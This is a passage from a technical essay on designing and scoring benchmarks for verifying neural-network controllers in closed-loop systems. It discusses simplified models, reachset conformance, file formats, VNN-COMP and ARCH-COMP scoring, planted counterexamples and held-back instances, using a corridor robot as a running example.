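Researchers often lower several settings at once. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a quadrotor with six state variables, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and ten control steps. The competition's version has twice as many variables, a larger network and 50 steps. In the smaller model, the network sets the tilt angles directly, as if the drone could tilt instantly. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the competition's docking spacecraft with a new controller, and studies how strongly disturbances in thrust affect its motion. Both are legitimate research problems, but neither result can be compared with the competition's, so a designer should give each variant its own name.

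### How simplifying can change the answer

In the competition's single pendulum problem, a change in timing reversed the result. The pendulum starts 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. A network sets the torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Three tools proved that this system meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can't represent a torque that stays constant between updates, so its developers had the network update the torque continuously. With that change, the pendulum takes more than half a second to come within 1 radian of upright from one corner of the starting set, which violates the requirement. Akinwande and colleagues found that the requirement also fails when the pendulum's motion is modeled in discrete steps.

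Surprisingly, this controller performs worse when it reacts faster, possibly because the network chooses a stronger torque at a larger angle, and holding that torque for 0.05 seconds brings the pendulum back sooner. Whatever the cause, a requirement that depends on the exact control interval has too small a margin, because timing varies on real computers. A designer could let the interval vary between, say, 0.045 and 0.055 seconds, and loosen the requirement until simulations meet it across that range.

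Simplified disturbances can have the same effect. In the vertical collision avoidance benchmark, for example, the answer for a descent of 22.5 feet per second depended on which fixed habit the pilot was assumed to have. The simple car has a small unknown error in its acceleration, which JuliaReach's developers treated as constant. A constant error can be much less harmful than a changing one. This error can add no more than 0.001 to the car's speed over the whole run, so the simplification probably matters little here, but it could matter a lot if the disturbance were a gusting wind.

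### How little a proof may cover

JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor's requirement for the full starting set, in which six of the quadrotor's variables may start anywhere within 0.4 of zero. It succeeded in about ten seconds when that limit was reduced to 0.004. Each of the six ranges is then 100 times narrower, so the proof covers (1/100)⁶, or 10⁻¹², of the full set's volume. Covering the full set with pieces of this size, one after another, would take around 300,000 years.

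CORA's proof for the pole on a cart also used a smaller starting set, with each of the four ranges cut to 40 per cent, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the volume. Covering the full set would take 81 pieces of this size. If each took as long to prove as the first, the whole proof would take about five hours, although the outer pieces may well be harder.

A proof can also look stronger than it is when judged by the share of the starting volume it covers. For the docking spacecraft, JuliaReach succeeded after its developers halved the range of both starting velocities, which keeps a quarter of the volume. But this also lowers the fastest permitted starting speed from 0.396 to 0.198 metres per second. The speed limit never falls below 0.2, even at the dock, so no run in the smaller set starts close to breaking it. A designer who offers smaller starting sets should publish them as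 separate instances and include the most dangerous starts in some of them.

### Finding the source of the difficulty

The docking problem is hard for reasons its designers probably did not intend. The plant is simple, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit. But they also report that CORA's computed set "explodes over time", which would prevent a proof even if the limit were straight. This suggests that the network causes at least part of the difficulty.

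A designer can find out what makes a problem hard to verify by changing one setting at a time. For docking, one variant could replace the curved limit with a fixed maximum for each velocity, and another could use a smaller network trained to imitate the original. If only the first variant becomes easy to verify, the curved limit is what makes the original hard.

The competition's double pendulum does not allow this kind of comparison, because the instances with the "less robust" and "more robust" networks also differ in their limits, durations and update intervals. Two tools proved the requirement for the less robust network and three refuted it for the more robust one, but we can't tell from these results how robustness affects verification.

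If the curve turns out to be the problem, the designer could replace the round speed limit with a polygon drawn just inside it. Any velocity inside the polygon also obeys the original limit, so a proof would still be valid. However, a 16-sided polygon cuts up to 2 per cent off the limit, or about 0.008 metres per second. This is slightly more than the smallest margin at the start, so the designer might also have to lower the starting speeds slightly.

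### When a proof about a simple model carries over

If every behaviour of the full system is also a behaviour of the simple model, a safety proof about the simple model holds for the full system. A violation found in the simple model may not occur in the full system, because the simple model can have behaviours that the full system lacks.

Suppose a real robot brakes at 3.1 to 3.6 metres per second squared, depending on the floor. From 2 metres per second, it needs between 0.56 and 0.65 metres to stop. A simple model that allows any braking rate from 3 to 4 gives 0.50 to 0.67 metres. If the wall is 0.7 metres away, both the model and the robot always stop in time. At 0.66 metres, the model can crash even though the robot can't. A model that used only the average braking rate would always stop within 0.60 metres, so it would appear safe with the wall at 0.62 metres, where the real robot might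 hit it.

Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, use a precise version of this condition, called reachset conformance. For the same test and at every time step *k*,

*Y*ₖ(real system) ⊆ *Y*ₖ(model)

where *Y*ₖ is the set of all outputs the system could produce at that step. This condition is both necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over. It is less strict than trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each complete run, and so it works with simpler models and smaller uncertainties.

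The weaker condition does not guarantee that every kind of requirement proved for the model also holds for the real system. Suppose that in a model, a robot is either at a door after one minute and in the hall after two, or the reverse. The real robot stays in the hall. The model allows that position at both times, so the condition holds. But every run of the model visits the door, which the real robot never does. A proof that the robot reaches the door carries over only if, at some moment, every position the model allows is at the door.

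To build such a model, researchers start with equations and add unknown terms for whatever the equations leave out. They then measure the real system's behavior and calculate the smallest ranges for these terms that put every measurement inside the model's reachable set. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) does this for two robots with three degrees of freedom. Its equations are linear, with uncertainty in both the motion and the switch when the robot makes contact. A designer could use the same approach for a gripper.

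Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to car brakes on a test bench. They calculated the ranges from six recorded tests, and the model's sets also contained the measurements from two others. After they doubled a setting in the brake's pressure controller, a new measurement fell outside the old model's set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and they had to widen the ranges. They also proved that connecting conformant parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop gives a conformant whole. A designer can therefore build a conformant model of the plant alone and connect it to any network. The result is looser, though, since their combined model gave wider sets than one fitted to the whole brake.

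For a real machine, the condition can only be checked against recorded runs. Lützow and colleagues add a statistical guarantee, but a robot on a floor more slippery than any in the data may still leave the model's set.

This suggests a better way to simplify. The designer of the six-variable drone could keep the tilt angles out of the state and add an error to the acceleration, large enough to cover the time a real drone takes to tilt. The tool would have fewer variables to track, and a safety proof would still apply to the full drone. But if the error is too large, the tool may report only false alarms.

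### Controllers trained to be easy to verify

A designer can also make a problem easier by training the network differently. In the competition's navigation task, a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using either of two networks of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method meant to make it robust. CORA took 411.6 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach's time fell much less, from 134.9 to 22.5 seconds.

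Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) describe the training method in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary training looks at one state at a time. Their method surrounds each state with a small box of radius *ε* and computes a set that contains every output the network could give for states in the box. It then penalises wide sets. For the critic, a second network that predicts future rewards, the quantity to minimise is

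½(*c* − *y*)² + (*η*/*ε*) ln *d*

where *c* is the centre of the set of predictions, *y* is the target value, *d* is the width of the set and *η* is a weight. Because of the logarithm, halving the width brings the same benefit whether the set is wide or narrow. Without the first term, the network could do well by giving the same answer everywhere. The controller's training has a similar penalty on the width of its set of commands.

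The training makes the network less sensitive to small errors in its input, and it also tightens the sets that a verification tool computes. Wendl and colleagues could verify their controllers with input errors up to nine times larger than with standard training. Using such training makes a problem easier without making it less realistic, as long as engineers could train the deployed network in the same way. They can't do so with a proprietary model that they have no access to.

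The designer then has to decide whether entrants may train their own networks. The docking problem shows that this choice can strongly affect the difficulty. The competition's docking network remains unverified, but Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers of their own, each with one fixed command per cell, and certified all three over a larger starting region and more than 850 steps. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The controllers lost little performance, with average rewards between 2.99 and 3.07, against 3.10 for the competition's network.

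Someone who needs a docking controller would be happy with this result, but it is little help in judging which tool is best at analysing a given network. It therefore seems best to offer both versions, one where everyone analyses the same network and one where entrants bring their own, which must also reach a stated level of performance.

If entrants are allowed to change the network, they may change it to suit their verification tool. Kresse and colleagues tested a car controller that had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but failed certification. They repaired it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The simulated runs rarely reached some of these cells, and it is unclear whether the changes prevented rare crashes or only false alarms.

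### An illustration: one robot at five levels

A graded family is a set of related problems that start easy and become more realistic. In an invented example, a round delivery robot, 60 centimetres across, drives at 1 metre per second down a corridor 2 metres wide. It must stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls and reach a door within a minute. The corridor, the robot's dynamics and the steering network are the same at every level.

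| Level | What the robot receives | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its position and heading, with small errors | Only the closed loop of steering and motion |
| 2 | Five laser distances | A network has to estimate the position and heading |
| 3 | A full laser scan | About 1,000 inputs, some of them missing |
| 4 | A camera image | A learned sensor model and changing light |
| 5 | A camera image, with people in the corridor | Other people's choices |

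The errors at level 1 connect it to the levels above. Suppose the steering network imitates a simple rule that turns the robot at −*y* − 2*θ* radians per second, where *y* is its estimated distance from the centre line in metres and *θ* is its estimated heading error in radians. If the estimates are wrong by at most *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the robot starts close to the centre line and pointing straight ahead, then for small angles it never gets further from the line than

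*e*₁ + 2*e*₂

Errors of 10 centimetres and 5 degrees take up about 27 centimetres, leaving 43 centimetres between the robot and the wall. The requirement is 30 centimetres, so the network has some room to differ from the rule.

A level 1 proof that allows for all errors within set limits also covers levels 2 to 4, provided that the perception network's errors stay within the same limits. Entrants at those levels can therefore try to prove only that the network meets this condition. If the network exceeds the limits in a few places, the robot may still be safe, but entrants would have to analyse the whole loop to show it. If level 1 gave exact values instead, a proof there would not apply to the other levels.

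At level 3, a designer should expect few complete proofs at first, since the tool used on the racing car handled only about 40 rays. Level 5 also needs a rule for stopping. Suppose people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The robot travels 0.35 metres before it stops, while a person can walk 0.96 metres towards it. To keep half a metre between them while it is moving, the robot has to react when a person is about 1.8 metres away. The deadline for reaching the door should apply only when the corridor is clear, because otherwise a person standing still could make the requirement impossible to meet.

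### Whether everyone would stay at the lowest level

Researchers might publish results for level 1 and ignore the other levels. They need positive results, and a proof about a "delivery robot" sounds good even if the robot is given its position instead of having to estimate it. The simplified quadrotor shows that this worry is reasonable. Level 1 also has little value by itself, because an engineer could use the simple steering rule instead of the network.

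There is some evidence that harder levels would attract attention, particularly if partial progress counts. In the camera-based braking problem, an earlier group reported which 3,868 cells it had left undecided, and Akinwande and colleagues then worked on those cells and settled 1,116 of them. The unsolved docking problem has also attracted researchers who did not enter the competition. A designer can encourage such work by dividing each level into many instances, such as one missing laser ray, then two, then three. Researchers can search for failures at all five levels, so even the camera levels should produce some results early.

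A graded family would also let the competition's organisers add harder instances each year while keeping the easy ones the same. Sasaki and colleagues want harder benchmarks, but they kept all 12 in 2026, partly because a stable set shows progress from year to year. Once several tools can prove level 1 in seconds, that level can serve as a check that a new tool works.

The upper levels may still go unsolved. If nobody solves them for years, the family will in practice be another small benchmark, despite its realistic name. Every result should therefore state its level, so that nobody mistakes a proof about a robot that is told its position for a proof about one that must work out its position from what it sees.

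## Packaging the problem and scoring the answers

Groups can compare their results only if they attempted exactly the same problem, and a description in prose can't guarantee that. In their 2026 description of the competition's vertical avoidance benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues include an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute. The mistake matters because the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft reaches the required rate. An aircraft that descends at 19.5 feet per second and accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* reaches a climb of 1,500 feet per minute in about 5.5 seconds. With the printed unit, it would still be accelerating when the run ends after ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues also write that the time until the aircraft meet falls by one each second, but their equation adds one. The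 published code may well be correct, but anyone who rebuilds the system from the text could end up analysing a different one.

### What to publish

A designer should therefore publish files that run, and use prose only to explain them.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Equations | Code for the plant, with units, parameter values and the time between commands |
| Network | The weights, with any scaling of inputs and outputs built in |
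| Requirement | The formula, the starting set, the time limit, one run that meets the requirement and one that breaks it |
| Simulator | A fixed version, with every setting and the size of the time step |
| Data | The recordings behind the sensor model, including those kept out of training |
| Baseline result | The answer from at least one existing tool, with its settings, running time and hardware |
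| Licence | Permission to copy, change and republish every file |

Scaling of a network's output is easy to overlook, and an entrant who misses it verifies the wrong controller. In the competition's TORA benchmark, the command is the output minus 10 for one network and 11 times the output for the other two. The docking benchmark avoids this problem by including the scaling in the network as extra layers.

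Entrants can use the two example runs to check that they have understood the requirement correctly. The licence matters most when someone finds a mistake, because without it other groups may have no right to publish a corrected version.

### The network file and the property file

Researchers who verify networks in isolation already have standard file formats for two of these items. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a network's weights and the operations that turn its inputs into outputs, so a group can train a network in one program and analyse it in another. VNN-LIB stores the property to check.

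Suppose a corridor robot's network receives the distance to the left wall in metres, *X*₀, and outputs a steering command, *Y*₀, which is positive for right. The robot must steer right whenever the wall is 0.3 to 0.5 metres away. In the original version of VNN-LIB, the file would be:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.3))
(assert (<= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
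```

The last line is the opposite of the requirement, because the file describes a counterexample. If a tool shows that no input satisfies every line, it has proved the requirement. If the designer forgets to reverse the requirement, the tool will report a good controller as unsafe.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out weaknesses in these formats. In one of its examples, a simple property of a network with 792 inputs takes a couple of thousand lines to write. The original VNN-LIB had no formal definition and could refer to only one network at a time. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence, so tool builders have to look elsewhere for the details.

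The developers of VNN-LIB announced version 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it has a formal grammar and allows several networks and nonlinear conditions. That competition, the yearly contest for verifying neural networks in isolation, included a nonlinear cruise control benchmark available only in version 2.0.

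### Why closed-loop problems have no common format

Neither file has a place for the plant's equations, the time between commands, or what happens to a command until the next one arrives. ARCH's organisers therefore share each plant as a function, such as a few lines of MATLAB, and each requirement as a text file. Sasaki and colleagues want a standard like VNN-LIB for closed-loop problems, possibly a single file that also specifies how the network and plant connect. immrax's developers were solving a different pendulum problem, and such a file would have made that obvious.

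Some designers fit a closed-loop question into the existing file formats by making the plant part of the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, cersyve, that does this for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each file contains the controller, the plant and a learned certificate. The certificate is a network that marks some states as safe, and it plays the same role as the invariant in the highway proof. A tool has to check only one step of motion, so the standard formats are enough.

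With this approach, designers may be tempted to simplify the plant. In another benchmark, the designers replaced a quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof about that network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### Running every tool the same way

For the 2026 closed-loop competition, each team submitted instructions for building a container, which is a package that holds a program and all the other software it needs. An automatic system ran all the tools on the same server and stored the submissions and results in a public archive (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*). Anyone can therefore repeat a run later, even if the tool has changed since. Running times still depend partly on the programming language, so small differences in them are weak evidence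 that one method is better than another.

VNN-COMP's organisers rent machines from Amazon. Some tools need a graphics processor and others need many CPUs, so teams choose from three machines that cost about the same. Renting has become expensive as the competition has grown, so in 2026 the organisers published their evaluation software for teams to run on their own servers. A designer without a budget could also publish the evaluation software and ask entrants to submit containers that others can check.

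### How VNN-COMP awards points

Anyone may propose a VNN-COMP benchmark. The proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours. Teams that enter tools then vote on the benchmarks. Those with at least half the votes go into the regular track, and others with at least one vote go into an extended track.

Many people who propose benchmarks also enter tools. Of the 22 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed or helped to propose seven. Few other people have the expertise, so this overlap doesn't mean that the benchmarks are unfair. But it is a good reason to invite proposals from engineers with no tool of their own, such as those at the aerospace company Collins, which contributed networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out.

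A tool earns 10 points for a correct "proved" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. If a tool is right with probability *p*, answering is worth more than "unknown" only if

10*p* − 150(1 − *p*) > 0

so *p* must exceed 15/16, or about 94 per cent. Speed earns no extra points. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

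When tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must provide an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. In 2025, they found that the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored everything twice, first with an exact check and then with a tolerance that also accepted inputs that missed a violation by up to a millionth. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that adding the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place. It had a much larger effect on the number of answers counted as wrong in the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks.

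| Tool | Score, exact check | Wrong answers, exact check | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

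The number of errors rose from 62 to 495, and all 433 additional errors were "proved" answers that the exact check had accepted. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because the tolerance slightly enlarges the set of outputs that count as violations. One tool can therefore correctly prove the original property while another finds an output that violates it only under the tolerance.

The organisers changed the check again in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted range, and one fixed program computes the output. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but tools that answered "proved" are not penalised. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to a borderline instance and both get full marks. This is a reasonable compromise, because the organisers have no reliable way to tell which tool is right.

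Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. α,β-CROWN won again. It had won every year since 2021, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. Vibecheck came second, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Two people at Stony Brook University had created vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A reported counterexample is easy to check by running it, but a reported proof is not. If a tool wrongly answers "proved" and no other tool finds a counterexample, the tool still gets 10 points. This is most likely on hard instances, where few other tools give any answer. The count of wrong answers is therefore a lower bound on the true number.

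SobolBox shows how this can distort the results. It samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Under the exact check in 2025, about 95 per cent of them counted as correct, just above the accuracy at which guessing raises a tool's score. With the tolerance, 63 per cent did.

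One remedy is to include instances whose answers the designer already knows. *SoundnessBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of networks with hidden counterexamples. Its designers chose certain inputs in advance and trained each network to answer incorrectly on them, but correctly and stably on most other inputs. The usual quick searches miss these counterexamples, so a tool has to attempt a proof, and any claim to have proved the property is wrong, because a counterexample exists. The original set has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples.

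Passing such a test is limited evidence that a tool is sound. Suppose a bug gives a tool a 1 per cent chance of wrongly proving each false property, independently of the others. The 60 instances in the 2026 competition would then have a chance of 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent, of exposing the bug. A full set of 206 would have an 87 per cent chance. Developers can also learn from the competition's description that every instance in this benchmark has a counterexample, so they could avoid penalties by making a tool answer "unknown" to all of them. Mixing planted and ordinary instances without labelling them would prevent this.

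Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers of both kinds. Its designer generated 100 3-SAT problems, half of which have a solution, and translated each into a ReLU network whose property fails exactly when the problem has a solution. These networks have little in common with trained ones, so a tool could pass this test and still have a bug in, for example, its handling of convolutional layers.

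A designer could also plant failures in a closed-loop problem by training the corridor robot's network to steer into the wall from one small region of starting states. The region has to be large enough that small changes in the simulator don't remove the failure, but small enough that random runs rarely start there.

For any closed-loop failure, entrants should submit the starting state, every disturbance and every choice a person in the model makes, such as the pilot's acceleration at each step. The designer can then replay the run in a fixed simulator and repeat it with a smaller time step, since coarse steps produced false crashes in the highway problem. Tools that search for failures in an approximate model need this check most. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) learns a model from a few runs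 of the system, searches it for failures and tries each one on the system itself. If a failure turns out to be a false alarm, the method uses that run to improve the model.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A more direct remedy is to require a certificate with every "proved", meaning a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. Suppose that, in one branch of a proof, a tool has to show that *y* ≥ 1, *y* ≤ 2*x* and *x* ≤ 0.4 can't all be true. Its certificate could specify doubling the last inequality and combining it with the other two, which gives the contradiction 1 ≤ *y* ≤ 2*x* ≤ 0.8. The checker only has to do this arithmetic for every branch and confirm that the branches cover all cases. It doesn't rely on how the tool found the proof, so a bug in the search can't make it accept a false one.

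Researchers who verify ordinary software already use separate checkers. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that the field's 2026 competition evaluated 61 verifiers for C programs along with 16 validators, which check the evidence that verifiers produce. For neural networks, Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

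The certificate may be very large, because a hard instance can have millions of branches. A closed-loop certificate would also have to justify the bounds on the plant's motion at every step. KeYmaera X did this for the highway problem, but people had to write the proof. If the designer stated the wrong requirement, the certificate will only confirm that the proof of that requirement is correct.

A checker can also miss rounding errors. Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, while the robot's computer rounds every result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors may add a network's terms in different orders, which is one reason a counterexample can work on only one machine. Some tools, including PyRAT on ordinary processors, allow for rounding in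 their own calculations, but a proof about one order of operations may not cover another.

The designer can avoid most borderline disputes by choosing limits that leave some margin. If the closest known run of the corridor robot passes 0.3000001 metres from a wall, a limit of 0.3 metres makes a poor instance. A limit of 0.29 metres would test nearly the same property, and rounding would be very unlikely to change the answer.

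### Comparing different kinds of answers

Four groups could attempt the corridor problem and all give correct answers that mean different things. Suppose one proves that the robot is safe from 80 per cent of the starting states. Another simulates 3,000 random runs without a crash, which puts the crash rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The third searches for crashes and finds one from a starting state the proof doesn't cover. The fourth supplies a runtime monitor that warns of most crashes.

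| Answer | What it establishes | What to report with it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | No run from the covered states breaks the requirement in the model | Which states it covers, its assumptions and any certificate | One valid failure from a covered state in the same model |
| Probabilistic bound | Failures are rarer than a stated rate when runs are drawn in the stated way | How the runs were drawn, their number and the confidence level | A clearly higher rate in new runs drawn the same way |
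| Failure found by search | The requirement is false | Everything needed to replay the run, and how many runs the search took | A replay that meets the requirement |
| Monitor | Some failures come with a warning | Missed failures, false alarms and the time between warning and failure | Clearly worse rates in new runs |

A failure on the real robot shows that the model is incomplete, but it does not refute a proof about the model. A single failure also does not refute a probabilistic bound, because the bound allows for some failures.

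A monitor's two error rates are hard to interpret unless we know how often failures occur. Suppose it gives a warning in 95 per cent of runs that end in a crash and in 2 per cent of safe runs, and one run in 1,000 ends in a crash. In 100,000 runs, it would give warnings in 95 of the 100 runs that crash and false alarms in 1,998 of the 99,900 safe runs. Fewer than one in 20 warnings would be followed by a crash. If the robot stops at every warning, this many false alarms may be acceptable in a corridor but not on a motorway.

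Results should also include how much effort the search took, since a failure found after ten runs suggests a much worse controller than one found after a million. Kötz and colleagues count experiments on the real system instead of computing time, which makes sense when each experiment takes a person and a robot an hour.

### One score or several

A single score gives researchers a clear goal, makes the results easy for outsiders to understand, and can penalise wrong answers. Without a penalty, a tool that always answered "proved" would do well on any benchmark where most properties hold. A ranking can also attract entrants. VNN-COMP, which ranks its tools, has 13, while ARCH's closed-loop category, whose organisers deliberately do not rank tools, has four. But closed-loop tools are also harder to build, so the scoring may explain little of the difference.

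The disadvantage is that the designer has to set the relative value of different kinds of result, and nobody can justify the values chosen. If a proof earns 10 points, it is unclear how many a crash rate below 0.1 per cent should earn. Even the scoring in VNN-COMP, which recognises only "proved" and "violated", involves some debatable choices. Each benchmark counts equally, so when the best tool solves every instance, one of the 12 instances in the cersyve benchmark is worth 8.3 points and one of the 1,080 in a text-classification benchmark is worth 0.09.

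The penalties can also have less effect than they appear to. With the tolerance, SobolBox had 382 more wrong answers, which should have reduced its score by 57,300 points before scaling. That is more than five times what a tool could earn on the largest benchmark, yet SobolBox's total fell by only 64. The organisers apparently don't let a benchmark's score drop below zero. If so, a tool that already has zero on a benchmark can make further mistakes there without losing more points.

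For a robot with learned parts, it seems better to score each kind of evidence separately and report the scores side by side. The designer could score proofs by the share of starting states they cover, and searches by the number of runs they need to find a failure. An engineer deciding whether to use the robot needs to know if it is provably safe from most starting states but known to crash from one, and an average would hide this. Some groups will still submit only the kind of evidence that makes their tool look best, so the designer should also publish which kinds each group left out.

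### Tuning, held-back instances and retirement

Developers who enter VNN-COMP, like those who enter ARCH, can tune their tools to problems they have already seen. Wooding's (2026) *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, which left more than seven weeks for tuning. In the closed-loop competition, JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from a billionth for the single pendulum to 0.5 for docking.

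The simplest safeguard is to ask developers for two results, one with any settings they like and one with a single set of settings for the whole problem. The gap between the results shows how much expertise the tool needs. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, and its developers report that they do no tuning, so the gap need not be large.

Held-back instances are a stronger safeguard. VNN-COMP asks proposers for a program that generates instances from a random number, and in 2025 participants had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final set. This hides details such as which images will be used in the test, but usually not the networks. For a robot, the designer could also hold back networks. The racing car team trained 12 similar networks, and could have published six for development and kept six for the test. The designer has to check held-back instances especially carefully,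 because entrants won't see them in time to report mistakes.

Coding agents make held-back instances more important. If two people with a coding agent can build a leading tool like Vibecheck in two months, developers can also tailor methods to the published instances much faster than before. Such methods may be sound but useless on any other robot.

A problem that a basic method can solve no longer helps to compare advanced ones. In 2026, one of VNN-COMP's organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches briefly for counterexamples and then applies one standard bounding method, without splitting anything into cases. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools. Ladner and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is of little further use for measuring progress if SuperSimple solves nearly every instance in it. A designer could publish a similar baseline with the problem and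 retire any level on which the baseline solves, say, 90 per cent of instances.

Some old instances can be made harder instead. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but is more difficult to analyse. One way to do this uses a neuron whose input *z* always lies between 1 and 3, so that it is always active and simply outputs *z*. Since

*z* = 2 + ReLU(*z* − 2) − ReLU(2 − *z*)

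two neurons can replace it, and each of them may be active or inactive. If the answer to the original instance is known, it also applies to the new one, which makes this another source of instances with an answer key. But the added difficulty is artificial, so it tests the tools without making the problem any more like a real robot.

Retired instances should stay online under their original names so that developers can rerun them after each change to a tool and check that its answers haven't changed. A corrected problem needs a new version number, because otherwise readers can't tell which system a published proof is about.
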